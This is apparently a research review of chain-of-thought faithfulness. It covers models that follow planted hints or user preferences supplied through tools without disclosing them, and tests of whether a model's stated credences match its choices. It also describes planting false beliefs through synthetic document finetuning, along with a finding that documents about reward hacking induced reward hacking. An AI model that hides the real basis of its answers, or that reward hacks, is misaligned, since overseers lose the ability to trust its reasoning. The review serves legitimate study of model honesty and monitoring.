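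The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which model judges the chains of thought. In August 2026, Redwood Research published a replication of Chen's experiment with 30 models. When Claude 3 Opus judged DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, the rate was close to Chen's figure, but Claude Opus 4.8 found far more acknowledgement in the same texts. Nobody has established which judge is right, so comparisons between models or hints within one study are safer to rely on than any single percentage.

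Redwood ran the replication because Anthropic had written in several system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, that recent models no longer followed such hints enough for the test to work. Redwood found that every Claude model it tested still followed them, though the newer ones did so less often. An automated system ran the experiments under human direction, and the post's author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

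All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because a correct hint counts only if the model first got the question wrong, and a model may get such a question right on a second attempt without any help. When Redwood removed the questions that a model sometimes solved without a hint, the median gap fell to 19 points. The comparison still rests on few questions, since models seldom got them wrong at first. But Young describes a similar result from Cornish and Rogers's *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles.

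A model given a correct hint can often find a sound argument for the hinted answer, and the argument is complete without the hint. Sound reasoning is therefore not evidence that the model worked without help.

Redwood warns that it had only summaries of many newer models' reasoning. The latest GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely acknowledged them in what Redwood could read. The models may not have mentioned the hints in their full reasoning, or the summaries may have omitted those mentions.

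### Preferences that arrive through a tool

During a task, a model often gets information from an email, web page or stored memory that it retrieves with a tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACE-Eval, a test of whether getting information this way affects what models write. Its scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, have no single right answer. The test has 5,000 prompts that include information about the user's leanings, such as whether the user is liberal or conservative, and another 100 that leave it out.

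The information is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the preference. It appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and the wording is the same either way. The researchers wrote the tool call, so the model didn't choose to look anything up.

Gema and colleagues had 15 open-weight models answer every prompt three times. Among the answers that sided with the user, they counted how many had a chain of thought that recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the user's preference came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

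A model that seldom sides with the user has few such decisions to record, so the researchers also calculated how often each model sided with the user without recording the decision. If half of a model's answers side with the user and 40% of those omit the decision, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. This rate was higher for tool results on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

These figures could overstate how often models leave premises unwritten. If a model wrote "the user is liberal" and then argued for resettlement without connecting the two, FACE-Eval would count the decision as unrecorded even though the model had written the premise down. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which reuses the test, likewise tells its judge to ignore a passing mention and to answer no when in doubt.

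Some answers may also match the user's preference by chance. Each scenario appears with both preferences, so a model that ignored the user and always picked a side would match the user's preference half the time. Across the 15 models, 43% to 58% of answers sided with the user, depending on how the preference arrived. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by using only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but the model might have taken one on a second attempt, even without the cue. If preferences that arrive through tools influence models less, more of the matching answers will be coincidences, with no influence to disclose, which could explain part of the gap.

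The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to score how far each answer had been tailored to a preference. Its scores separated tailored answers from the rest with an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Letting it read the chain of thought as well as the conversation and the answer raised accuracy by at most 0.019, and made no detectable difference for preferences that came through tools. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models recorded fewer decisions about preferences in the user's message.

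### Contradictory answers to paired questions

Models can also leave out influences that researchers did not plant. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", each in a separate conversation. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time.

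When a model answers yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", or no to both, the premises in its two chains of thought suggest opposite beliefs about which is bigger. The model may have no view and simply guess. If it guesses independently and says yes half the time, it will say yes to both questions in 25% of pairs and no to both in another 25%. If it says yes 80% of the time, it will say yes to both in 64% of pairs and no to both in only 4%. A strong imbalance between the two kinds of contradiction therefore points to a habit of favouring yes or no, with the written argument justifying whichever answer the habit produced.

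A habit of saying yes isn't a premise, because it isn't a claim. Writing the habit down would have been more honest, but it wouldn't have completed the model's argument.

The model could still have a stable belief that it fails to use. To test this, a researcher could repeatedly ask for the size of X and the size of Y in separate conversations. If the model gives consistent figures, it has information that should have settled both questions, but the wording of the question kept it from using that information. The model would then resemble Elga and Rayo's witness, who relied on different beliefs in different tasks. If the figures vary, there is no good reason to attribute to the model a belief about which is bigger, and the premises in each text would show at most what it relied on in that conversation.

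### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments confuse two faults. An unfaithful explanation misrepresents how the model reached its answer, whereas an incomplete one leaves out part of how it did so. A language model carries out many operations in parallel, but a text has to present them one after another, so it can include only some of them. They argue that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, though they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

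They first ran the standard experiment on three small instruction-tuned models and found that about 80% or more of the switched answers came without an acknowledgement of the hint. They then applied other tests to the same chains of thought. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The answer changed in roughly 20% to 40% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B when the hint came from a professor, and usually in fewer than 20% for the other two models. In some settings with larger models, it changed in up to 72% of cases.

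Their second piece of evidence is a measure called faithful@k, which is the probability that at least one of k chains of thought mentions the hint. The researchers generate 128 answers to a question and keep the n answers that switch to the hinted option. If c of these mention the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k texts chosen at random all omit the hint. The researchers average the result over the questions. With a professor's hint, the small model Gemma-3-4B reached about 0.9 at k = 16. With hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, the small models' results barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava reason that the measure should rise with k if the omissions are due to incompleteness, and stay flat if they are due to real unfaithfulness.

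But faithful@k rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint only some of the time. If 100 answers switch and 10 of them mention the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is about 84%, although 90 of the 100 texts still omit it. A rising curve therefore doesn't show that the texts without the hint are otherwise accurate. Also, k is the number of texts, not their length, and a supervisor normally has only one to read.

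Evidence is mixed on whether models disclose more when they reason at greater length. Gema and colleagues found that GPT-OSS models recorded their decisions more often in longer reasoning, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling showed no general improvement. Young found no consistent relationship across models between the length of the reasoning and the rate of acknowledgement.

The third piece of evidence is more direct. Zaman and Srivastava separate two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. To measure the indirect route, they take a chain of thought that a model wrote after seeing the hint but that doesn't mention it, and attach it to the question without the hint. To measure the direct route, they put the hint in the question but attach a chain of thought that the model wrote without it. These figures are invented:

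| Question | Chain of thought | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| No hint | Written after seeing the hint | 40% |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 30% |

The indirect effect is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points, and the direct effect is 30 − 10 = 20 points. In the real experiment, the indirect effect of the professor's hint was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata that gave away the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares.

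So a chain of thought that omits a hint can still contribute to the answer, which is evidence against the view that such texts are always added afterwards and have no effect. But some chains of thought state their answer, and a model that receives a text ending in "so the answer is B" may just copy it. The indirect effect could then be large even if none of the premises in the text influenced the answer.

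Some omissions also can't be excused as mere incompleteness. The kidney model needn't mention that the laboratory tested the right patient's blood, because a reader would assume this. The colleague's remark is different because, by assumption, it reversed the decision. Even if every sentence is true, a text that gives the minor reasons and leaves out the decisive one will mislead a doctor who wants to know why the model ordered the test.

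### Many small nudges

The post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes that a hint slightly changes many of the choices a model makes as it writes, including which facts it brings up, how it phrases them and whether it goes back to check a step. For example, a sentence that favours the hinted answer might have a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and a 10% chance with it. On this account, there may be no single premise missing from the argument.

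Small biases in individual reasoning steps can add up to a large change in the final decision. Suppose the kidney model makes 11 independent points about the patient, each either for or against the test, and goes with the majority. If each point is equally likely to go either way, the model orders the test half the time. If the colleague's remark raises the chance that each point favours the test to 60%, the model orders it 75% of the time. With 101 points, it would do so about 98% of the time.

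To test the account, the researchers gave a distilled 14-billion-parameter model questions that included a professor's hint towards a wrong answer. They chose chains of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied the first few sentences into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with more and more of the text. Across 30 problems, the model generally gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences. This increase began before the end of the text, so the model repeating a stated answer can't explain the whole effect.

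If this account is right, the model may really have used the premises in the text. The colleague's remark would influence which premises the model thought of, without being one itself. A reader looking for a gap in the argument might not find one. In the researchers' informal tests, even leading models that could easily answer the original question often accepted the flawed reasoning. Hinted texts did contain fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", and a simple classifier based on word counts could tell them from unhinted ones 65% to 75% of the time. That is enough to detect a tendency across many texts, but not to show that a particular text is biased.

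One reason models leave hints out, according to the post, is that training rewards text that helps them reach correct answers, and mentioning a hint usually doesn't help. This explanation doesn't require a motive to deceive. In the post's account, nudges can also do only limited harm, because at each step the model has to recognise, without writing anything down, which sentence favours the answer it is being pushed towards. A complicated plan would be hard to carry out this way.

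This evidence comes mainly from one distilled model. In Lewis-Lim's study, models trained to reason by reinforcement learning had high confidence in a hinted answer from the start, so nudging may describe distilled models better. Nudging also seems a poor description of cases where metadata states the answer, because there the hint's effect mostly did not depend on the written reasoning.

### Can researchers recover an unstated premise?

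The simplest way to look for an unstated premise is to run the model many times on the same prompt. If 10 out of 100 chains of thought mention a colleague's remark in the prompt, a reader has good reason to suspect that it also influenced some of the other 90. Removing the remark from the prompt then shows whether the decisions change. Rerunning the model doesn't help when it never mentions the influence, as with most of the metadata hints in Zaman and Srivastava's small models.

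Another way is to look inside the model. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, which translates the numbers a model computes partway through its blocks into the words they make most likely. In chains of thought that never mentioned the professor, they looked for places where words such as "Stanford" or "professor" were among the top five. These words often ranked that high near the word "answer", at turning points such as "however", and at the beginning of numbered steps. Information about the hint was therefore active in the model at points where the text did not mention it.

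This still doesn't recover a premise. The researchers knew which words to look for because they had planted the hint. The word "professor" also isn't a proposition, since it could be part of "the professor is probably right" or "ignore the professor". Chalmers raises this difficulty about methods that detect only concepts. And the model may represent the professor only because the prompt mentions him, without relying on what he thinks. The same doubt applies to probes for a model's unwritten awareness of being tested.

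Hint experiments are still a good place to develop such methods, because the researchers know what the prompt contained and whether the hint changed the answer. For the kidney model, they could find the internal trace of the colleague's remark, suppress it without changing the prompt, and check whether the model still orders the test. If the model reverts to the decision it makes when the remark is absent from the prompt, and suppressing other information of similar strength has no such effect, that is good evidence that it relied on the remark.

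## Do models' decisions fit the beliefs they state?

An observer can learn more from many decisions by the kidney model than from one, because a single decision is compatible with many credences. If the model states a credence for each of a thousand patients and decides whether to test each one, the observer can check whether a single agent could hold all those credences and make all those decisions.

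### Two tests that don't need the model's preferences

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, start with a looser standard of rationality than Savage's. Their agent doesn't always take the option with the highest expected utility. It gives each option a probability, and chooses the probabilities that make

q₁U₁ + q₂U₂ + … − C(q)

as large as possible. Here q₁ is the probability of taking the first option, U₁ is that option's expected utility given the agent's credence, and C is a penalty. The penalty is strictly convex, which means that a mixture of two sets of probabilities costs less than the average of their costs. One common penalty makes the agent spread its choices over several options. Another discourages it from departing from a default way of behaving, as some training methods for language models do.

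With the first kind of penalty and two options, the agent takes an option with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D is the option's advantage in expected utility over the other. In the kidney example, the advantage of ordering the test is 3p − 1, where p is the credence. A near-rational model would therefore order the test about 40% of the time with a credence of 0.2, and 55% of the time with a credence of 0.4. One surprising test order is no evidence of a false report, so evidence has to come from the pattern over many patients.

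The sufficiency test checks whether the stated credence contains everything the model used to judge how likely the disease was. Suppose the model states 20% for 1,000 patients and orders a diagnostic test for 400 of them. If it acts on a credence of 20% every time, each patient has the same chance of being among the 400, so the disease should be about equally common in the tested and untested groups. If 30% of the tested patients have it and only 10% of the others do, the model responded to something that its stated credence left out. The model can pass even if it underestimates the risk, as it would if 35% of both groups had the disease.

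An observer can run this test without knowing how much weight the model gives a missed case, because the same credence leads to the same probability of ordering a diagnostic test whatever the model's utilities and penalty. The observer must assume that the value of an outcome depends only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill. A model that favored testing older patients for their age alone would fail the observer's test if older patients had the disease more often. Yamin and colleagues count such a preference as part of the model's belief, because no observer could tell the two apart.

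The monotonicity test checks whether choices move in one direction as the stated credence rises. When a patient is either ill or well, each option's expected utility changes linearly with the credence that the patient is ill. The advantage of ordering a diagnostic test over not ordering it therefore also changes linearly, so it can't rise and then fall. If the model orders the test for 20% of patients at a stated credence of 0.1, 70% at 0.3 and 40% at 0.5, no preferences can explain its choices.

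With three or more options, the observer gives each option a number between 0 and 1 for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when she is well. Nobody knows the right numbers, so a computer searches for the set that makes the average of the chosen options' numbers rise most steadily from one band of credences to the next. The margin is the smallest rise between neighbouring bands under that set. If the margin is negative, every possible set makes the average fall between at least two neighbouring bands.

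### Why passing a test proves little

Yamin and colleagues describe an agent that chooses at random and reports a random credence. Its choices are unrelated to who is ill, so it passes the sufficiency test even though its report is unrelated to its choices. A monotonicity test would catch the agent if the test required the probability of the relevant choice to rise with the reported credence, but not if it only required that the probability never fall, because the probability is the same at every credence.

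A model can also pass the monotonicity test but fail the sufficiency test. Suppose it estimates each patient's risk precisely but reports the risk only as 10% ("low") or 30% ("high"). It passes the first test because it orders more medical tests in the high group. It fails the second because, within each group, it orders them for the sicker patients.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when a near-rational agent with the stated credences could have produced the same data. The proof allows a slightly wider class of penalties. They say that passing is closer to failing to refute the stated credences than to confirming them, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

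The two tests would miss even an honest mistake in scale. If the kidney model always stated half of its real credence, patients with the same stated credence would still have the same real credence, and its choices would still rise with both. The tests can't distinguish a model that believes the probability is 20% from one that believes it is 40% but consistently writes 20%.

### How well clinical decisions fit

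Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four medical questions: whether a patient had structural heart disease, whether a patient had diabetes or prediabetes, whether a child had a fever and whether a crying infant had colic. For 200 cases, with five repetitions, each model gave probabilities in one context and decided in another whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and question failed a statistical version of the sufficiency test. To measure the size of these failures, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis first from the stated credence alone, then from the credence and the model's decision together. If the credence were sufficient, adding the decision wouldn't improve the prediction.

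| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the decision | 95% interval | Average monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 0.074 |

Yamin and colleagues describe the failures as small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, but less so for heart disease, where adding the decision reduced the error by 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22.4% for DeepSeek-R1. The monotonicity results were better, with a margin that was clearly positive in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly negative only for Llama's decisions about fever. In the other six, the margin may have been zero, so the choices may not have risen steadily with the stated credence.

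Failing the sufficiency test suggests that a model knows more than it states, but noise in the stated probabilities could also cause the failure. When the researchers repeated a question, these probabilities had a standard deviation of about 0.1 on average. Suppose a model has a stable credence of 0.3 but sometimes states 0.2 and sometimes 0.4. Its decision then gives a second noisy estimate of that credence, and the two estimates together predict the diagnosis better than the stated probability alone.

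The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with one another. For example, a patient's overall chance of heart disease should equal the average of her chances under each possible value of an unknown detail, weighted by how likely each value is. The models' answers generally broke this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here, so a model's choices can follow its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are inconsistent.

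### One belief behind sixteen answers

If any single statement of a credence is noisy, it makes sense to infer the credence from many answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026) do this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that would explain several observed ones. Bryan Wilder also co-wrote the Yamin study, so the two studies aren't independent.

Smolin and Wilder asked nine models for 16 answers about each of 500 cases in three domains. The first domain was screening for chronic kidney disease, with data from a US national health survey. The second was Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. The third was predicting which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result. Three of the 16 answers were probability estimates, given as a number, a range and a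 verbal rating. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions.

The researchers assumed that each model had one degree of belief, z, about each case, and that all 16 answers depended on z with some noise. For a decision, they used the formula

log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z,

where β is positive, so that a higher z always makes a yes more likely. They fitted α and β separately for each kind of decision. They then estimated z for new cases from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, and also did the reverse.

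The researchers scored the predictions by taking pairs of cases that a model had answered differently and counting how often the predictions put them in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second latent variable or allowing more complicated curves did not detectably improve the predictions.

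For the best models, predicting decisions from the single stated number gave more than 90% of the improvement over chance that the researchers got from using all the other answers. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask a model for its credence. When the researchers predicted kinds of decision, or whole domains, that they had left out of the fitting, the predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but got worse for the others.

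A simple risk score could produce some of this pattern. If a model rated every patient by age and blood pressure and used the rating for all 16 answers, that single number would predict the answers well. An interpretationist could call that number a belief, but on a representational view researchers would still have to find it inside the model. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that these are evidence of belief.

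### Does the model use the threshold it was given?

In a prompt that almost exactly matches the kidney example, Smolin and Wilder tell the model that failing to screen a patient who has the disease is twice as bad as screening one who doesn't. In another version, they tell it to screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, and in a third, they offer it a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. An agent that only cares about the expected score should say yes in every version when it thinks the probability of disease is above one in three. They also used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

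Smolin and Wilder used the fitted formula to calculate each model's threshold, the value of z at which it was as likely to say yes as no. Of the three models they show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the thresholds in its instructions. The thresholds of Qwen3 32B and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B were further off and depended on the wording. Weaker models often had a higher probability threshold for accepting a bet than for making the equivalent medical decision. As Smolin and Wilder point out, risk aversion could explain this difference, so it isn't necessarily irrational.

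These thresholds help separate a single slip from a regular habit. Suppose a model with the 2-to-1 costs usually orders the test when it states a probability of at least 15%. If it states 20% and orders the test, this is its usual behavior, and the observer has no reason to infer a credence above one third. If its usual threshold is 33%, the same order is a rare exception, and a slip or an unusual credence on that occasion becomes more likely.

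The scale of z comes from the probabilities the model states, so a model that always stated half its real credence would look like one that used half the correct threshold. But when a model's thresholds match its instructions across several levels and wordings, as Terra's roughly do, consistent misstatement is hard to believe, because the model would also have to misapply every threshold by an amount that happened to cancel it out.

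### Does the named reason explain the choice?

A model may also state which consideration decided its choice, and that statement can be wrong even when its choices are orderly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models choices between two options that differed in four respects. Two drugs, for example, might each have low, medium or high efficacy, safety, durability and ease of adherence. Neither option was better in every respect. The model had to reply with one letter for its choice and one word for the deciding consideration, such as "A. Safety."

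For each model and subject, the researchers used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each attribute had in the model's choices, and another 100 to test the estimates. Suppose the weights are 1.5 per step for efficacy and 1.2 per step for safety. If drug A is one step better on efficacy and two steps better on safety, efficacy adds 1.5 in A's favour and safety adds 2.4. Safety then best explains a choice of A, even though one step of efficacy counts for more than one step of safety.

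The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. But the models named the attribute with the largest contribution in only 61.0% of cases. They weren't naming attributes at random, since when the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named the replacement at most 0.3% of the time.

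Part of the gap between 80.4% and 61.0% comes from how Freedman and Toni calculated it. They used the attribute that most favoured the option they predicted, even when the model chose the other one. In those cases, a sensible reason for the model's choice could hardly match that attribute. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the rate among those choices would be about 76%. Disagreement was also more common in close calls. In a further analysis based on the option the model chose, the two attributes disagreed in 42% of the cases where the top two contributions were closest and 11% of those where they were furthest apart.

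The researchers took 314 cases in which the named attribute and the inferred one differed, and removed each attribute from the problem in turn. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. Some choices would have changed anyway, since two answers to variants of the same problem differed about 27% of the time in the main experiment. So the named attribute often had little effect on the choice, and the inferred one, which had more, went unstated.

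GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B named an attribute closer to the inferred one in all three subjects when reasoning was turned on or increased. For Ministral-3-14B, the match got worse in all three, but its reasoning version was a separately trained model whose choices were also harder to predict.

### Separating a bad decision from missing information

An agent may act unwisely because it goes against its beliefs or because it lacks information. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these causes by splitting expected regret into the sum of two parts. Regret is the amount by which an action falls short of the best one. The first part, the belief–action gap, is how much the agent loses by not taking the best action given what it believes. The second, the value of perfect information, is how much more it could gain by knowing the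 truth before it acted.

In the kidney example, the model orders the test at the stated costs, and an agent that knew the truth would lose nothing:

| Credence | Expected loss from ordering | Lowest expected loss given the credence | Belief–action gap | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

With a credence of 0.2, half of the regret comes from acting against the belief. At 0.4, the decision fits the belief, so all the regret comes from not knowing whether she is ill.

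Okcu and colleagues applied this to GPT-OSS 20B as it moved around a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it saw the whole grid at every step. For this analysis, the researchers trained probes on the model's activations to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, rather than asking it what it believed. They inferred how much it valued each position from its moves. They then compared its moves when forced to act immediately with its moves after reasoning.

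| Average over 3,194 decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fit its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs were less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the improvement doesn't simply come from more definite beliefs about the grid.

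However, blurred readings can shrink the gap even when the model's decisions and real beliefs stay the same. Suppose a model orders the test for two patients, with a credence of 0 for one and 0.4 for the other. The gaps are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, and the values of information are 0 and 0.6, which average 0.3. If a poor probe reads 0.2 for both patients, the average gap falls to 0.4 and the average value of information rises to 0.4. The total is still 0.8, but the decisions appear to fit the beliefs better.

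In the grid, the probe's top guess for the model's position was exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning but only 13.1% afterwards. Since the whole grid was visible, the model may still have known its position without representing it clearly at the last few tokens of its reasoning. The inferred values are also uncertain, since they predicted only 29.2% of new moves without reasoning and 45.2% after it. Random guessing among the four moves would predict 25%. The drop from 0.467 to 0.268 is therefore weak evidence at best.

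In a more direct example, the model chose to move into a wall in three decisions. When the researchers showed it the same grid and asked whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes each time. An observer who assumed the model was rational would have inferred that it thought the way was clear. But three decisions, picked because they were failures, can't show how common such mismatches are, and the question may have drawn the model's attention to a wall it had ignored when it moved.

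### How beliefs and choices change during reasoning

A model's credence can depend on the reasoning it happens to write. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five statements of the probability from each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities stated for a case came from which piece of reasoning they followed.

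They also collected all 16 answers after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict those that followed another about the same case, but answers that followed the same piece generally predicted each other better. The models therefore seem to start with some general opinion about a case and revise it as they write.

In the grid, Okcu and colleagues forced the model to choose a move at points throughout its reasoning to track which move it preferred. Its preference stopped changing at what they call the commitment point. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, and by then the model had changed its preferred move six times on average. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could also identify when the text settled on a move, the forced choice almost always settled first.

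When the model changed its preferred move, its reports about the grid rarely changed too. The researchers asked it six questions as it reasoned: whether there was a wall in each of the four directions, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Of 682 changes in preferred move, only 14 (2.1%) came with a change in whether any of the six answers was correct. But a model can change its route for reasons these questions don't cover, such as noticing that a corridor further on is a dead end.

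What the model had written did affect its choice. When the researchers combined the grid from one decision with reasoning from another, the model gave the move that matched that reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for its original move on that grid. Adding a sentence that named another move as correct also usually changed the choice, though less often when the model was already confident. Pushing the activations towards a particular move worked in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a random push. Like the injected reasons about Einstein, the added sentence stated a decision, so its effect doesn't show that the model was using the premises in its text.

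### Credences stated outside the chain of thought

None of these studies infers a model's credence from the chain of thought that led to its decision. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate contexts and told the models to add no other text. Freedman and Toni asked for the choice and the reason in one reply but forbade any further explanation. Smolin and Wilder asked the models to reason before answering but analysed only the final answers.

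When a model states its credence and makes its decision in separate contexts, it can't base the decision on a figure it has just written. If its decisions still fit its stated credences, both probably draw on something stable in the model.

The disadvantage is that a mismatch becomes harder to interpret. A model might state 20% in one conversation, then reason its way to 40% in another and sensibly order the test. Its decision wouldn't fit the 20% it stated, even though each conversation was consistent. A match also doesn't establish that the model's decision depended on any figure it wrote while reasoning.

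Researchers could run the sufficiency test on the figures in the chain of thought itself. Smolin and Wilder's kidney prompts would suit this, because the model reasons about the patient before it decides. Among the patients for whom the model wrote 20% before deciding, the disease should be equally common in those it chose to screen and those it didn't. If the disease is more common in the screened group, the model used information about the risk that the figure left out. If it is equally common, the model could still have chosen first and then written a figure to justify the choice, so the researchers would also have to change the figure and see whether the decision changed.

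## Do beliefs implanted by training appear as premises?

Nobody knows what the kidney model believed before it wrote "20%", so it's impossible to check whether the figure reflects that belief. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model a false claim and then looking for that claim in its reasoning. Hint experiments also plant known information, but they put it in the prompt, where the model can read it at every step. Training puts the claim in the model's weights, along with the rest of what it has learned.

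Suppose researchers train the kidney model to believe that a certain hay fever tablet greatly raises the risk of kidney disease. They give it the notes of a patient who takes the tablet, ask only whether to order the test, and compare its responses with those of a copy without this training.

| What the model writes | Training changes the decision | Training doesn't change the decision |
|---|---|---|
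| It mentions the tablet's supposed risk | It probably relied on the claim, and the text shows this | The claim is a premise without effect, or other considerations outweighed it |
| It doesn't mention the risk | The claim is probably an unstated premise | There is no sign that it used the claim |

Even in the top left cell, the model might have decided first and mentioned the tablet afterwards. But here the researchers know which claim to look for, and they usually don't when they read a chain of thought.

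### How to implant a belief

The most successful method so far is synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on invented documents that treat a claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it in this way:

1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
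2. A language model listed types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks. It then thought of specific documents, wrote them and revised them.
3. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put the same short marker at the start of every invented document, but didn't train the model to produce the marker.
4. They trained the model to predict the next token of this mixture, as in its original training.

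The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so the model was trained on roughly 20 million tokens about one claim. The web pages and the marker help keep the model from mentioning the claim in unrelated conversations.

Documents like these can change what a model does as well as what it says. In the preliminary work *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it, but training on them could make it more or less common. The training may have changed the models' habits directly, without the models reasoning from the premise that they tend to cheat. A change in behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that a model uses the implanted claim as a premise.

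### Which false facts took hold

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model. They measured "belief depth" by whether the model used the fact in related tasks, maintained it when challenged, and represented it in its activations the way it represents genuine knowledge. The third measure overlaps with Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief-like internal states.

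| Type of false fact | Example | Result of finetuning on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold, and even the strictest probes couldn't detect it |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold, and the strictest probes missed three out of five |
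| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly took hold, but the strictest probes could detect it |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny, and probes could detect it |

The result for recent events is less impressive than it looks because the researchers chose surprising real events. The false versions, in which the events didn't happen, often seemed plausible to the model before any training.

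They compared finetuning with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the best one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that, for example, the model associates baking a cake with 450°F instead of 350°F.

To test whether models used the false oven temperature, the researchers asked them to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial bakeries, or estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompted and finetuned models both used implanted facts in tasks like these, but directly edited models mostly didn't. *Propagation and Pitfalls* (2024) had found a similar problem with earlier editing methods, which worked well when researchers asked about the edited fact but badly when the model had to reason with it. In one example, the edited model wrote an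 incoherent chain of thought.

Prompting did much worse when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find errors in a text that contained the false fact, and had another model argue against them for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while finetuned models usually defended it unless it was obviously false. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't really change what a model believes.

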